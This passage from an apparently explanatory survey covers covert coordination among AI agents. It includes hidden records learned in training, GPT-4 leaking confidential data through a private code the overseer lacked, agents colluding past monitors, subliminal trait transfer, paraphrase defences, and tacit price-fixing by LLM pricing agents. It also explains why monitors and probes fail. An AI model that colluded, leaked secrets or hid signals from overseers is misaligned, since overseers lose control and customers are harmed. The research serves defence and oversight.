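Training can also teach a model to use a method that nobody rewards directly. In a variation on the packing puzzle, Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer to the hidden problem. The 35-billion-parameter model learned nothing, but a model about eleven times larger reached 100% within 30 steps and kept an accurate hidden record along the way. The prompt described the method, so the model only had to discover that it was useful.

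Other experiments fall between instructing a model to communicate secretly and letting it choose freely. Motwani and colleagues gave GPT-4 confidential information about companies, told it repeatedly not to share any, and had a user ask for investment advice. GPT-4 refused until the user mentioned shared knowledge that could serve as a private code and that the overseer supposedly lacked. It then passed on the information. The user had prompted the leak, against the developer's instructions.

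In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents that didn't know which others would collude found partners through clues in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without being told to signal. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges. The clues were enough for the agents to recognise a shared intention but often too vague to justify an alarm, because honest agents also hint, agree and offer help. A monitor strict enough to catch every such exchange would probably flag a lot of legitimate teamwork.

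Agents also collude openly. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's helped each other with their tasks in ways their developers hadn't intended.

The difference between instructed and chosen collusion has also misled people who build detectors. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes examining agents' activations as well as their messages, and introduces a test called NARCBench. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), probes had an AUC of 1.00 on collusion like that in their training data but did substantially worse when conditions changed.

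*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) casts doubt on the good results too. In the earlier tests, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. The paper adds agents that receive the instruction but refuse, and finds that the probes mostly detect who received the instruction, not who decided to follow it. One alarm caught 93% of colluders at a 1% false-alarm rate in the round when the instruction arrived, but it too relied mostly on recognising the instruction. Such a probe might help against an outsider who plants instructions, but it would be far less useful against agents that start colluding on their own.

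### Traits that pass through ordinary data

A model can also influence another through harmless-looking text when neither is trying to communicate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment on this effect, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the numbers contained no reference to cats. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

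*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data for being in the wrong format, but the trait still got through. The paper also describes chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before. In chains where the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly over later generations.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to teacher and student starting from the same weights, the numbers that set a model's behaviour. Training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to make it more like the teacher in other respects too. They could not produce the effect between unrelated models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) still treats shared starting weights as a requirement.

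*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that they aren't required, although they make a large difference. The researchers trained thousands of small students under many settings and compared each with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any control was. Chance would rarely have put more than about 4% of students in that group.

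| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect was usually weak, but one student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher gained 61 points. Tang and colleagues used models with around a billion parameters or fewer, so the effects may differ in size in larger models. They also found transfer when they trained the whole model, which contradicts the suggestion in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains only small added components.

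Subliminal learning involves no hidden message for a monitor to decode and no intended receiver, so it isn't steganography. But the data may still differ measurably from ordinary data. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. In one family of models, the randomized sequences retained between 40% and 92% of the effect. A developer with an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare how often the two models use each number, though a difference wouldn't show which trait, if any, the data carried.

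### Rewriting messages and restricting channels

An operator who can't detect hidden messages can still try to destroy them, as the wartime censors did. A second model can paraphrase everything an agent writes before anyone else receives it. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser. Several methods could hide multiple bits in an answer without noticeably harming its quality, but paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, an agent would need to write about 43 kilobytes, or roughly 7,000 words, to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

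Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy on mathematical reasoning questions. On a test of general requests, it lowered the quality of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 8%. Paraphrasing may also spoil text whose exact wording matters, such as code or a contract.

Rewriting only suspicious messages takes less work than rewriting all of them, but it again requires a detector. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) tests defences of this kind against senders that adapt, and also measures their effect on innocent replies. By the third round, the defences were rewriting 16 of 48 innocent replies.

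Paraphrasing can't remove every hidden signal, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Motwani and colleagues prove that what remains depends on how much freedom the agent has in choosing what to say. If several statements would serve equally well, the agent's choice among them can carry a signal, and paraphrasing will preserve that signal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a related case, in which every message is true and harmless but their sequence coordinates the agents.

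Reducing that freedom is therefore more dependable than rewording. If an agent can send only one of eight fixed status reports, each report carries at most 3 bits, however clever the agent is. The operator also has to limit how often the agent reports, since timing can carry information too. But agents can then no longer explain unexpected problems to each other, which is often why an operator uses language models.

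Restricting tools also helps. Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 could carry out strong encryption only when it had a program that ran code. They also suggest removing texts about steganography from training data, but warn that thorough filtering is difficult and can make a model less capable. Taking away an agent's random number generator is less promising, because they prove that a sufficiently capable network can produce its own unpredictable numbers from varied inputs.

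Using unrelated models makes some kinds of coordination harder. Subliminal learning, for example, was typically much weaker between model families than within one model. Shuffling or paraphrasing the training data is less certain to help. Earlier studies found that either could destroy the effect, but much of it remained when Tang and colleagues scrambled the numbers in their training data. Choosing a different developer's model doesn't guarantee independence, because capable models from different companies tend to make similar errors.

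### Collusion without messages

None of these measures stops agents from colluding without communicating. Two shops can each notice that the other responds to price cuts with its own, and decide to keep prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of German petrol stations, whose margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after they adopted pricing software. The software had no communication channel and wasn't based on language models.

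Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models as pricing managers. Copies of one model ran competing firms for 300 rounds. Each agent knew its own last price and profits and its rivals' last prices, and reasoned in writing before choosing the next price. None could send messages, and no instruction mentioned cooperation. Lee and Park scored the outcome as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

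Competitive profit is what firms earn when no firm could gain by changing its price while the others kept theirs the same. A score of 0 means the firms earned the competitive profit, 1 means they earned as much as a monopoly would, and a negative score means a price war.

| Model | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
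| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

All three proprietary models kept profits above the competitive level, and two copies of Sonnet came close to the full monopoly level. The three-firm averages come from only six runs per model and some varied widely, so the models' exact ranking is uncertain.

The agents sent no messages, so a monitor that reads messages would have had nothing to examine. Reading the agents' reasoning would have helped with some models, such as the Claude models, which priced cooperatively when they wrote that they meant to cooperate. But Mistral 7B also earned slightly more than the competitive profit, and its reasoning contained no cooperative language. GPT-5's reasoning gave the most accurate account of which prices it was responding to, so a check for dishonest explanations would have been unlikely to flag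 it. An agent can describe its reasoning truthfully without saying, or working out, that the result is bad for customers.

The reasoning does seem to affect the prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues, whose market Lee and Park adopted. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into the agents' reasoning, prices rose significantly. Small changes to the prompt also greatly affected how far prices exceeded the competitive level.

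Changing the number or type of agents can break the pattern. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language models instructed to value future profit settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. The markup rose to 36% with three models, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. When a language model faced a simpler learning algorithm, the two never sustained high prices in 1,000 rounds, because the algorithm couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to establish cooperation through pricing patterns. However, a language model differs much more from that algorithm than from another company's language model, and a regulator usually can't choose which software competing shops buy.

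Lee and Park recommend auditing outcomes, for example by testing whether prices stay above the competitive level. Researchers can calculate that level exactly in a simulation, but an auditor of a real market has to estimate it from costs and demand, and an error could make honest firms look collusive or hide prices that are too high. The audit also needs data from the whole market and may not show which agent is responsible. Lee and Park also suggest showing an agent hypothetical prices from its rivals and checking whether its stated reasoning still matches its choices, although an agent that recognises the test may reason differently.
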